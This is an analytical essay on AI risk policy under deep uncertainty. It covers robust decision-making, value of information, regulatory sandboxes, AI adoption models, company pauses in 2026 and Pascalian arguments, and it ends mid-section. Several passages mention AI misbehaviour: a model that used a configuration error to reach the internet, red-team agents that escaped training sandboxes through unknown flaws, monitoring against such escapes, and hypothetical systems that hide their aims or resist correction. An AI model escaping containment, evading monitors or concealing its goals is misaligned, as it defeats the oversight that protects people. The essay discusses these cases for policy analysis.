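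In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) compared robust policies with the precautionary principle and with maximising expected utility. Their test case was a simulated lake that can abruptly fill with algae if pollution passes an unknown threshold. They preferred robust policies to maximising expected utility under certain conditions, including deep uncertainty about potentially catastrophic effects. The RAND book's example is more useful here because it includes a costly precaution and the analysts' reasons for rejecting it.

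### Sixteen policies that failed

Lempert and colleagues asked what governments should do in the near term to keep economies growing and the environment healthy through the twenty-first century. The answer depends largely on whether pollution per unit of output falls faster than output grows, since total pollution will otherwise keep rising unless new policy reduces it.

They tested 16 policies. Each speeds up the yearly fall in pollution per unit of output by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in rich countries and by 0, 1, 2 or 4 points in poor ones. They judged the results by four measures of human welfare, two for rich countries and two for the world. One measure in each pair gives more weight to the environment.

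Slight Speed-Up, a policy that adds one point everywhere, looked robust by one of the rich-country measures, with regret below 0.1% of the best available result in almost every future on the map. But by the greener world measure, its regret was above 2% in most futures where the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell. Doing nothing had no regret in futures where the problem went away without intervention, but failed badly in the others. Crash Effort, which adds two points in rich countries and four in poor ones, did well in the dangerous futures but was an expensive overreaction in the safe ones. For each of the 16 policies, a computer search from 100 random starting points found a wide range of futures in which the policy failed badly by at least one measure.

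Lempert and colleagues also tried Slight Speed-Up in three scenarios based on the work of an environmental research group, one of which described social and environmental collapse. The policy prevented the collapse and did well in all three. Planners who had considered only those scenarios would have adopted a policy that fails in many others.

Under the adjustable policy that did best, governments set environmental targets for the next ten years and change their measures every year to meet them, but ease off if the cost gets too high. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) calls such a cost limit a "safety valve" for climate policy. The policy performed well by all four measures in a wide range of futures, though not all. With a cost limit, governments will ease off too soon if the danger is great and the remedy is also expensive. Lempert and colleagues describe accepting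 the remaining failures as a wager. They offer the study as a demonstration of the method, not as advice on the environment.

### Why settle for good enough?

In *Tough enough?*, Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad (2022) examine the rule behind this method, which they call robust satisficing. Satisficing means seeking a good enough result instead of the best one. The philosopher John Broome recommends a different approach for climate policy, which is to make a best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad object that the best policy under one guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that fit the evidence. They also object to rules that consider only the most pessimistic probabilities, or only the two extremes, because these ignore everything in between.

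They instead imagine each set of probabilities that fits the evidence as a voter. Under robust satisficing, each voter approves every policy whose expected result is good enough, and the policy with the most approvals wins. This is approval voting, unlike the more familiar plurality system, in which each voter names only a favourite.

Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. The mix wins under plurality voting. But if the ballot lists two versions of the mix, one with a more generous subsidy, the 60% may split evenly between them and the tax will win with 40%. Under approval voting, supporters of the mix can approve both versions. Vote splitting matters even more in policy analysis than in elections, because analysts can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

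For a similar reason, Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed floor to regret. When analysts measure regret, adding an option can change which of the existing ones are acceptable, as the contractor's shield did under minimax regret. This can't happen if a result is acceptable whenever it is above a fixed floor. They also point out that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe if people discovered that nothing could have prevented it, even though every policy would then have zero regret.

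Their defence is tentative. They acknowledge that some other voting method might be better than approval voting, and that robust satisficing is too recent for anyone to know from experience whether it leads to good long-term decisions.

### How counting futures brings back probabilities

Suppose analysts run a policy in N futures and score it 1 in each future where the result is above the floor and 0 in the others. If it succeeds in k futures, its share of successes is k/N, which is also its expected score if each future has a probability of 1/N. Choosing the policy that succeeds in the most futures is therefore the same as maximising the expected score, assuming all the futures are equally likely. The operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noticed this about their own measure of robustness in 1972.

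Mogensen and Thorstad have an answer for cases in which analysts count the sets of probabilities that favor a policy. If the evidence doesn't single out one set as correct, they argue, the sets are not rival hypotheses of which exactly one is true, so the share that favors the policy is not a probability. Studies that use robust decision-making usually count futures instead, and Mogensen and Thorstad concede that their answer is hard to give there, because exactly one future will happen.

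The choice of futures can reverse the result. Suppose a precaution breaks even when the probability of disaster is 2%, and the actual probability is somewhere between 0.01% and 10%. If analysts space their cases evenly across that range, taking the precaution is better in 80% of them. If they space the cases evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 1% and 10%, it is better in only 23%. The evidence doesn't favour either spacing. Choosing models raises the same difficulty, because an assumption shared by five models gets five times the weight of an assumption found in one.

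Lempert and his co-authors can reasonably reply that the count is not supposed to settle the matter. In a later paper they wrote that the method "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs. For example, in a climate policy study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, David Robalino and Lempert (2000) compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology and a combination of the two in 1,611 futures. They then worked out which policy would be best for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of the economy departing from textbook assumptions. The combination was best when both probabilities were moderate or large.

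This resembles the break-even test with two unknown probabilities instead of one. People can use it to identify what they disagree about, but somebody still has to judge whether the probabilities are large enough. The analysts also needed limits on the factors they varied. For example, they used earlier research to limit one measure of how strongly energy costs affect economic growth to between 0 and 0.1. With only a directional claim, they would have known that higher energy costs slow growth, but not by how much. Robust decision-making therefore requires ranges even when people don't agree on probabilities, and people who make directional claims haven't supplied those ranges either.

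### AI policies for high and low risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose measures that would help even if the risk were negligible. A commenter on their essay replied that the measures should also help if the risk is high. Together, these two conditions form a simple test of whether a measure is robust across two possible futures.

Many measures pass this test. If hospitals and power companies fix weaknesses in their software, they will be safer from both ordinary criminals and AI systems that break into computers. But a measure can help in both futures and still be inadequate in one of them, as Slight Speed-Up was. Better software security would be worth having if AI threatens human survival, but it might lower the risk only slightly.

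Taken alone, Narayanan and Kapoor's condition also favors some policies over others. It excludes any measure whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe, however likely the catastrophe is, so it would probably rule out a halt to AI development. A requirement that every measure be sufficient on its own in the most dangerous future might rule out almost everything except a halt.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, meaning society's ability to limit damage and recover from it. Backup power supplies and reserves of medical equipment, for example, are useful whether an AI system, a storm or a hostile state causes the emergency, so officials can justify buying them without agreeing on the probability of any one cause.

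Resilience measures might prevent extinction by stopping a smaller disaster from growing. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that serious damage by power-seeking AI, if it occurred, would grow until humanity permanently lost control. If resilience measures halved that chance, his overall estimate would fall from about 5% to 2.5%. For a $10 trillion loss, that reduction would be worth about $250 billion. Like other arguments for precaution, this calculation depends on an assumption about how much the measures would reduce the risk. Resilience measures differ in that they have other benefits, which may cover their cost even if the assumption is wrong.

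### A sandbox with a hard limit

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test new products under supervision while the regulator temporarily relaxes some rules. Britain's financial regulator introduced the first in 2016, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo argue in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) that something like a sandbox is the best policy for a regulator who doesn't know what a company will learn about its own technology.

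In the model, a company develops a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody can undo the development. The company learns privately about the technology as it develops it. Given the same information, it would take development further than the regulator wants, perhaps because other people would bear some of the harm. The regulator sets a tax that depends on how far the company goes, and looks for the tax that gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company learns and however it learns it.

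The solution is a fixed fee to take part, no further tax up to a certain level of development, and a hard limit at that level. Without a tax on extra development, the company responds freely to bad news, and if it decides to stop early, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too. The limit is for cases where the company is just optimistic enough to continue but the regulator, knowing the same facts, would stop. This can easily happen with rare and extreme harms, since every stage without a disaster makes the technology look safer. With no tax or limit, the regulator's losses can grow without bound.

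The regulator places the limit at the level L that maximises

U(L) + V(L),

where U is the company's expected payoff and V is the regulator's. Both expectations depend on the initial probability that the technology is beneficial. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore avoid assumptions about how the company learns, but they still need a probability of harm. A regulator who knows only that further development raises the risk has a reason to consider a limit but can't work out where to put it.

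If the regulator also learns, the sandbox limit should rise as the regulator becomes more confident of safety and fall as it becomes more worried. Even an adjustable limit can stop a company that has excellent evidence of safety, because the regulator can't tell that company from one that is only slightly optimistic. If the initial probability of harm is high enough, the best limit could be zero, which is a ban.

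### Can a costly precaution be robust?

The RAND study might suggest that robust decision-making always favours cheap policies that governments can change later. To test this, take the earlier $200 billion precaution, which certainly prevents a $10 trillion disaster. Suppose the government could instead spend $20 billion on monitoring and buy the precaution only if it sees a warning. The costs, in billions of dollars, are:

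| | No danger | Danger with a warning | Danger without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Monitor, then pay if warned | 20 | 220 | 10,020 |
| Pay now | 200 | 200 | 200 |

If danger always comes with a warning, monitoring is the robust choice because its regret is never above $20 billion. Suppose instead that 90 of 100 futures contain no danger, five contain danger with a warning and five contain danger without one. If analysts accept regret up to $100 billion, monitoring is acceptable in 95 futures and paying now in only ten. If they accept regret up to $250 billion, monitoring is still acceptable in 95, but paying now is acceptable in all 100, so they would recommend the costly precaution.

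They could even recommend it too readily. Suppose only one future in 1,000 contains danger, and that danger comes without warning. With the $250 billion threshold, paying now is acceptable in all 1,000 futures and monitoring in 999, so paying now wins. If the futures are equally likely, the expected cost of monitoring is $30 billion, compared with $200 billion for the precaution. A count of acceptable results doesn't reflect how much a policy costs as long as the cost stays within the threshold.

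A permanent ban on advanced AI would be much harder to justify by regret, because it would give up enormous benefits in any future where AI was safe. Analysts would probably find that a ban and unrestricted development both fail in many futures, as Crash Effort and doing nothing did, and look for something in between. But a fixed floor set just above catastrophe could make a ban acceptable in every future where countries complied with it, because lost benefits wouldn't count against it. Mogensen and Thorstad's preference for a floor therefore makes extreme precautions easier to defend. They suggest that being robustly good enough could be only a necessary condition, and that officials could use other criteria to choose among the policies that meet it. Those criteria could include the benefits lost.

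Lempert and colleagues, who developed the method, write that long-term problems generally call for adjustable policies, though they warn that officials can pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices. An adjustable policy also depends on someone noticing the danger in time. If an AI system hid its aims until after deployment, a policy triggered by bad behaviour in tests would come into force too late. Analysts who leave such futures out will tend to find that adjustable policies are robust, but if they include them, an early halt may be the only policy that stays above the floor in nearly every future, provided the halt would work.

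## Acting now or learning first

A government that hears a directional claim can pay for a precaution now, or pay for research and decide when the results arrive. Research might supply the missing error bars, so people who disagree about the precaution can often agree to study the risk first. But studies cost money, their results may be unclear, and the disaster may happen before the studies finish.

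### What it is worth to know the risk

The value of information is how much a decision's expected outcome improves if the decision-maker learns something before choosing. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100, and a precaution that fully prevents it costs 5. Two estimates of the disaster's probability, 1% and 20%, are equally credible, and one of them is correct. The precaution breaks even at a probability of 5%, so it is worth buying if the true probability is 20% but not if it is 1%.

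Acting now costs 5. Waiting without learning anything has an expected cost of either 1 or 20, which averages 10.5, so a government that must decide today should act. If it could learn the true probability first, it would pay 5 in the dangerous case and accept an expected loss of 1 in the other, for an average of 3. Learning the probability first is therefore worth 2, the difference between 5 and 3.

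Real studies are less reliable, and their value falls much faster than their accuracy. Suppose a study picks the right figure 80% of the time. If it points to 1%, there is a one-in-five chance that the truth is 20%, so doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1, or 4.8, just below the precaution's cost of 5. If the study points to 20%, the government pays 5. The average cost is 4.9 instead of 5, so the study is worth 0.1. A study that was right 75% of the time would be worth nothing, because the government should pay for the precaution whatever the result.

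These calculations used the two candidate probabilities and a judgment that they were equally credible. If the government were 90% sure that the true probability was 1%, it would not pay without further evidence, and perfect knowledge would be worth 1.5 instead of 2. Someone who knows only the direction of a risk can't do any of these calculations.

Bounds alone still tell the government something. If both are on the same side of the break-even point, they already settle the decision, so a study of the probability is worth nothing. If they are on opposite sides, they set a limit on what a study can be worth. With a lower bound l, an upper bound u, a break-even probability c and a loss L, the value of perfect information is at most

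L × (c − l) × (u − c) / (u − l).

In the example, the limit is 100 × 0.04 × 0.15 / 0.19, or about 3.2, so the government should refuse to pay 4 for a study of the probability, however it spreads its confidence between 1% and 20%. Research is worth this much only when the probability is either 1% or 20% and the average is exactly 5%. The government then has no reason to prefer acting or waiting, and either could be a large mistake. If it knows only the direction of the risk, the bounds are 0 and 100% and the limit rises to 4.75, so research could be worth anything from nothing to almost the full price of the precaution.

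### Two kinds of irreversible mistake

Learning first makes sense only if the government can still act on what it learns. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, 1974) analysed this for the development of natural areas. Suppose a dam is worth 6 to a region if engineers build it this year and 5 if they build it next year. The valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and people will learn which within the year.

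A planner who ignores the coming news compares 6 with the valley's average value of 5 and builds. A planner who waits can keep the valley if it is worth 10 and build next year if it is worth nothing, for an average of 7.5. Waiting is better because the planner can still build later but could never restore a flooded valley. Option value here is the extra value of keeping that choice open until the news arrives. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Claude Henry (1974) similarly found that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

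Advocates of precaution can use this argument whenever the harm is permanent. But Robert Pindyck (2000), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that precautions can be irreversible too. A power company that installs pollution filters can't get its money back if the pollution proves harmless, so waiting keeps open the option of not buying them.

In the first example, suppose the government could recover 4 of the 5 it spent on the precaution if the probability turned out to be 1%. Acting now would still cost 5 in the dangerous case, but only about 2 in the safe one (the 1 it couldn't recover plus an expected loss of 1). The average cost of acting now would fall from 5 to 3.5, and the advantage of learning first would shrink from 2 to 0.5. A precaution that the government can cheaply undo is therefore much easier to justify before the evidence is in.

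Permanent harm is a reason to hold back the activity, but spending that can't be recovered is a reason to hold back the precaution, so the net effect depends on which loss is larger and how much of it people could reverse. Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty*, add that expecting to learn more later can justify either more or less risk now, so it is not a general argument for either side. Someone who expects a clear diagnosis next month might take more risks now because she will be able to correct course, or fewer because she wants to be in good shape if the news is bad. Which is better depends on her attitude to risk.

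### Two models of AI, opposite advice

Economists have applied this reasoning to AI and reached conflicting conclusions. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at a random date, and some of the sectors that have already switched would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. The best plan is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and adopt slowly, speeding up only once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

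In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, the average wait for it is 20 years, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Under their formula, 20 years without a disaster lower the probability from 20% to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Adoption is slower at the higher growth rate because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage.

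They got the 20% by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk to allow for lesser harms. They acknowledge huge uncertainty about such figures. Their general advice to go slowly needs less precision than the 40-year timetable, but it still depends on the damage being large compared with the benefits.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Their model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". In his own model, people learn by doing. If the technology is harmful, the chance that they discover this in the first of two periods equals the share of it that society adopts, so they learn nothing if nobody uses it.

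Let b be the benefit of full use in one period, d the damage if the technology is harmful, and δ the weight that society puts on the second period compared with the first. If society can drop the technology after seeing harm, full adoption has a positive expected value when the probability of harm is below

(1 + δ) × b / (d + δ × b).

Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs he starts from give a plus. With a benefit of 1, damage of 5 and equal weight on both periods, the threshold is 33%, compared with 20% without learning. At a 30% probability of harm, the expected loss in the first period is 0.5. But society also has a 70% chance of learning that the technology is safe and gaining 1 in the second period, and this expected gain of 0.7 exceeds the loss.

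Gans compares each case with one in which nobody can learn. He calls people optimistic if they would adopt the technology without learning more about it, and pessimistic if they would not.

| | Society can abandon the technology | Society cannot abandon it |
|---|---|---|
| People learn by using it | Adopt sooner | Optimists adopt later, pessimists may adopt sooner |
| People learn in the lab | No change | Optimists adopt later, pessimists do not change |

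How society learns about harm can greatly affect how much of a technology it should adopt now, even when everything else is the same. In each of the following cases, the benefit and damage are the same, the probability of harm is 15%, and society can't abandon the technology. If nobody could learn anything, society should adopt it fully at once. If a laboratory would detect a harmful technology half the time, society should wait for the laboratory's report before adopting any of it. If only use reveals harm, Gans's payoffs imply that society should adopt about 71% of it immediately.

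Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of adoption mostly for simplicity, and they concede that early adoption may help people learn, though it may also increase the risk. The better assumption depends on the harm. Teachers will discover how chatbots affect pupils' motivation only after many pupils have used them for some time, but engineers can test whether an AI agent will break out of a restricted computer system without releasing it to the public.

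Gans is mainly concerned with harms from which society could recover, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument for faster adoption doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to use what was learned. In his Project Syndicate opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest studying trials in a few sectors, so they and Gans disagree less in practice than the models imply. A regulator could expand such trials as evidence of safety accumulated, much like the adjustable sandbox limit described earlier.

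### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired and about 30 governments backed, describes the choice as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may impose measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, a capability may spread before they have any protection against it. The dilemma is harder for AI than for many other technologies because new abilities can appear suddenly, which leaves little time between the first good evidence and the harm.

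In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people find, study and debate the risks, which would ease the choice between acting now and learning first. They object to requiring a high standard of evidence before regulators do anything, because the risks that are hardest to study would then go unregulated. Their 15 goals for regulators include having companies register advanced models, report incidents and admit independent assessors, and protecting employees who disclose dangers.

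A directional claim can support rules like these more easily than it can support a ban. They cost far less, so a smaller benefit justifies them, and a government can repeal them if they reveal nothing. But as with the study in the first example, the information they produce is worthless if no result could change the decision. A government that collects incident reports for years without saying what would make it act is spending money on information it won't use.

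The reports also have to include both the number of incidents and the number of tasks agents performed. If companies disclose only that there were 100 incidents, regulators can't tell whether agents misbehave once in every thousand tasks or once in every billion. With both figures, regulators could put error bars on the rate of misbehaviour, though not on the chance of a catastrophe unlike anything in the reports.

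Dario Amodei's proposals for American legislation, summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, include both measures that produce evidence and precautions. To produce evidence, companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. As precautions, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and regulators would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no values for these thresholds, but the evaluators' findings could help regulators set them if the evaluators did their work well.

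### What the pauses of 2026 bought

In 2026 AI companies paused some of their own work, which gave outsiders a chance to see what people can learn from a pause. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's research, states that "the case for a pause is a case for learning about those harms". A pause that gives people time to make a system safer can also be worthwhile, even if they never learn how dangerous it was, but this benefit is easy to confuse with learning.

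In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It set teams of agents to try to escape from the restricted systems in which it trains them. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, they succeeded by finding software flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its controls and resumed training on 1 October. It also said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting it.

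By the standard of the first example, this was worthwhile. The question was narrow, the tests could settle it, and the result changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI lost 11 days of work on its leading models, which is substantial for a company in a race but tiny compared with the years of delay in Acemoglu and Lensman's example. This was lab learning, since OpenAI could discover the flaws without releasing anything to the public.

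The number of remaining flaws is much less clear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Companies could estimate the number of remaining flaws by having two teams search independently. If the first team found 20 flaws and the second found 10, with five on both lists, the overlap would suggest that the first team had found about half of all the flaws. The total would then be about 40, with 25 found and 15 remaining. This estimate would probably be too low, because both teams would tend to miss the flaws that are hardest to find, but it would give outsiders a rough lower bound instead of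 an assurance.

The pause and the incidents that led to it provided much more information about OpenAI's defences than about the probability of an AI catastrophe. This is a reason to judge the pause as a security measure, which is how OpenAI presented it.

Anthropic delayed the release of a model for longer. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This indicates how much of its lead a company can lose by pausing deployment while its rivals carry on. A company can keep testing a finished model internally while holding it back, but it learns less about harms that appear only when many people use the model. If Gans is right about how people discover such harms, a delayed release mostly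 postpones the discovery, unless the company uses the time to run limited trials.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company wanted to improve security and alignment before training the model, that smaller research projects would continue, and that it would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. No incident had prompted the delay. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, more than 100 others were to follow, and the company said it had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

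Most of this provides protection rather than information. Fixing security problems makes the model harder to steal, even if nobody knows how likely theft was. The company did plan to learn whether its safeguards were good enough to begin training, but in early December the date for deciding had not arrived. The company also sets the standard for those safeguards itself. The techtrenches.dev post objects that nobody outside can check either the original date or the new one. Its author still believes that something moved, because Anthropic disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The embedded evaluators Amodei favours could settle such doubts if they could publish their findings.

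The delay may have gained less time than it seems. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. At that speed, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier, but safety researchers still get only six weeks.

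### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for a much broader slowdown than his company's delay. He says companies should improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Suppose AI systems then took an extra year or two to reach the most dangerous levels of ability. By his own account that would be a large sacrifice, since he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and a delay could postpone those cures.

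Suppose the extra time cost 1, in the units of the first example. It would be worth taking if it revealed whether the probability was 1% or 20%, since that knowledge is worth 2. If it produced only research that was right 80% of the time, it would cost ten times what the information was worth. Advocates of a slowdown would therefore make a stronger case if they said which questions a year of research could answer. For example, they could ask whether current methods can detect a model that deliberately hides its goals. This is a better question than whether AI is safe, because researchers can build such models and count how many the methods detect.

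In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. If he is right, the safety work alone could justify the extra time. But his claim is also directional, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. To support the claim, a company could publish the same safety measurements before and after a pause.

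### Whether the evidence comes in time

The first example assumed that the disaster could not happen while the government was still studying it. Now let f be the share of the danger that falls within the study period. If the true probability is 20%, the expected loss before the results arrive is 20 × f. The government then pays 5 for the precaution unless the disaster has already happened, which adds 5 × (1 − 0.2 × f). If the true probability is 1%, the expected cost is 1, as before. The average cost of learning first is

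3 + 9.5 × f.

Acting now costs 5, so learning first is better only if less than about 21% of the danger comes before the answer arrives. If the government could recover 4 of the 5 it spent on an unnecessary precaution, that limit would fall to about 5%.

Unlike an ordinary study, a pause can reduce f. If everyone stops building more capable systems, they postpone the danger from those systems and give researchers time to finish. If one of five equally dangerous companies stops and the others continue, f might fall only from 30% to 24%, which is still too high to justify waiting for the results. This gives Amodei a reason to want rules that bind every leading company, and it limits what his own company's six weeks can achieve.

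The value of f also depends on the kind of harm. Misinformation and software faults tend to cause small losses before large ones, so regulators can learn from the first cases and still prevent most of the damage. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction might give no such warning. If the disaster itself were the first clear evidence of the danger, the study would always finish too late. Learning first would then have the same expected cost as never acting, which is 10.5 in this example.

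## Tiny probabilities, huge stakes and the Pascalian objection

Supporters of a precaution who cannot wait for evidence often appeal to the stakes instead. They argue that if human extinction is possible at all, almost any sacrifice is justified to make it less likely. Critics call this a Pascalian argument, one in which enormous stakes outweigh a tiny or unsupported probability.

### The wager and the mugging

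The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers because God might reward them with eternal happiness. Any chance of an infinite reward has an infinite expected value, so it outweighs any finite sacrifice. The size of the chance makes no difference, since half of infinity and a billionth of infinity are both infinite.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) uses an imaginary dialogue to show that refusing to calculate with infinities doesn't solve the problem. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay him in extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected return is 100 days for the one Pascal gives up, and he hands over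 the wallet. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's original version, described in the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless he is paid, so the payment is a precaution.

Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger perhaps one chance in 1,000 of bringing back 100 livres, but a much lower chance of bringing back 20,000, because the man probably doesn't have that much. If the probability always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, a larger promise would not raise the expected value of the mugger's offer. Pascal's mistake is to decide later that the mugger is equally likely to keep any promise, however extravagant.

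The break-even probability, C / (e × L), falls as the loss L grows. If L can grow without limit, then for any cost and any probability above zero, some loss is large enough to justify paying. Someone who accepts this will pay any price to make a large enough disaster less likely, unless they are certain it is impossible.

The number of people alive today limits the stake in a warning of AI catastrophe if only present lives count, but the stake can grow almost without limit once it includes everyone who might live in the future. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a version of the mugging that needs no magic, in which a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action will affect it.

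### What "non-negligible" commits a speaker to

A directional claim alone doesn't rule out a tiny probability of harm, because it would be equally true if that probability were one in 10 quadrillion. Someone who adds that the probability is non-negligible has asserted a lower bound and has to defend it.

*The statement "IABIED" is true* (Kendiukhov, 2025) defends Yudkowsky and Soares's call to shut down the development of superintelligent AI. Kendiukhov argues that extraordinary precautions require only astronomical stakes and a "(relatively) non-negligible" probability of doom, not a 99% probability. He is right that 99% is unnecessary, but how low the probability can go depends on what the stakes include.

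Suppose, only for illustration, that a halt to AI development would cost $20 trillion and remove a quarter of the risk of extinction, and that we value each life at $1 million.

| Lives counted | Loss from extinction | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive today | $8 quadrillion | 1% |
| About a trillion, including future people | $1 quintillion | 0.008% |
| About 10 quadrillion, including future people | $10 sextillion | 1 in 125 million |

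Kendiukhov's principle is reasonable if only the living count, because "non-negligible" then means a risk of more than 1%, and people can argue about whether the evidence supports that. If 10 quadrillion future people count, the principle becomes Pascalian. The threshold falls to one in 125 million, and nobody has evidence precise enough to show that the risk is below that, so a halt would be justified by default.

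The principle also leaves out whether the precaution works. When people call a shutdown unrealistic, Kendiukhov replies that feasibility is different from desirability. But if poor compliance meant the halt removed only 0.25% of the risk, the break-even probability in the first row would rise from 1% to 100%. Kendiukhov's own case doesn't depend on a tiny probability, since he finds the book's arguments valid.

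### Are the probabilities tiny?

The simplest reply to the Pascalian objection is that published estimates of AI risk, such as the AI experts' median of 3% in the 2022 tournament, are not tiny. A patient can worry about a 3% chance of dying in an operation without relying on Pascalian reasoning.

This reply works only for people willing to defend the numbers, and they then face the charge of false precision. Narayanan and Kapoor make that charge in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They also compare the case for prioritising AI risk to Pascal's wager, because some people give extinction an unfathomably large negative value on account of all the future lives it would prevent. The two objections are hard to combine, because a critic who says that nobody can estimate the probability cannot also assume that it is tiny. The critic can say only that the advocate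 hasn't shown that it isn't tiny, which blocks the argument but doesn't show that the risk is safe to ignore.

### The price of limiting the stakes

Another reply is that there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, so nobody can keep raising the stakes. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate a problem with this reply in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower again. After 50,000 such trades, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long life, and she dies that night. If there is a limit to how good a longer life can be, she should stop trading at some point, but that means refusing ten times as many years for a barely higher risk.

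Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unwelcome implications. On "reckless" theories, any certain good is worth giving up for even the tiniest chance of a large enough prize. On "timid" theories, a slight increase in risk is sometimes not worth taking, however much the prize grows. On the remaining theories, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

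A limit on value leads to timidity. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life is close to the limit. One coin toss offers either that or an hour of misery. Another offers either 10⁸⁰ happy years or an hour and one second of misery. Someone who believes in the limit might choose the first toss because the extra second of misery matters more to her than all the extra happy years. Similarly, if happy lives in distant galaxies had already brought the universe close to the limit, greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty would have only trivial value. Beckstead and Thomas especially doubt that there is a limit to how bad things can get, and this reply needs such a limit to work for disasters.

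David Thorstad also gives a less abstract reason to doubt that the stakes are astronomical. He argues in *High risk, low reward* that preventing existential risk is worth much less if humanity faces a high level of it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk would raise that average by one century. The stakes become enormous only if later centuries are much safer. If the risk fell to 0.01% after this century, removing this century's 20% would gain an average of 2,000 centuries. An advocate who relies on astronomical stakes is therefore also forecasting the distant future, usually without error bars.

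### Ignoring small probabilities

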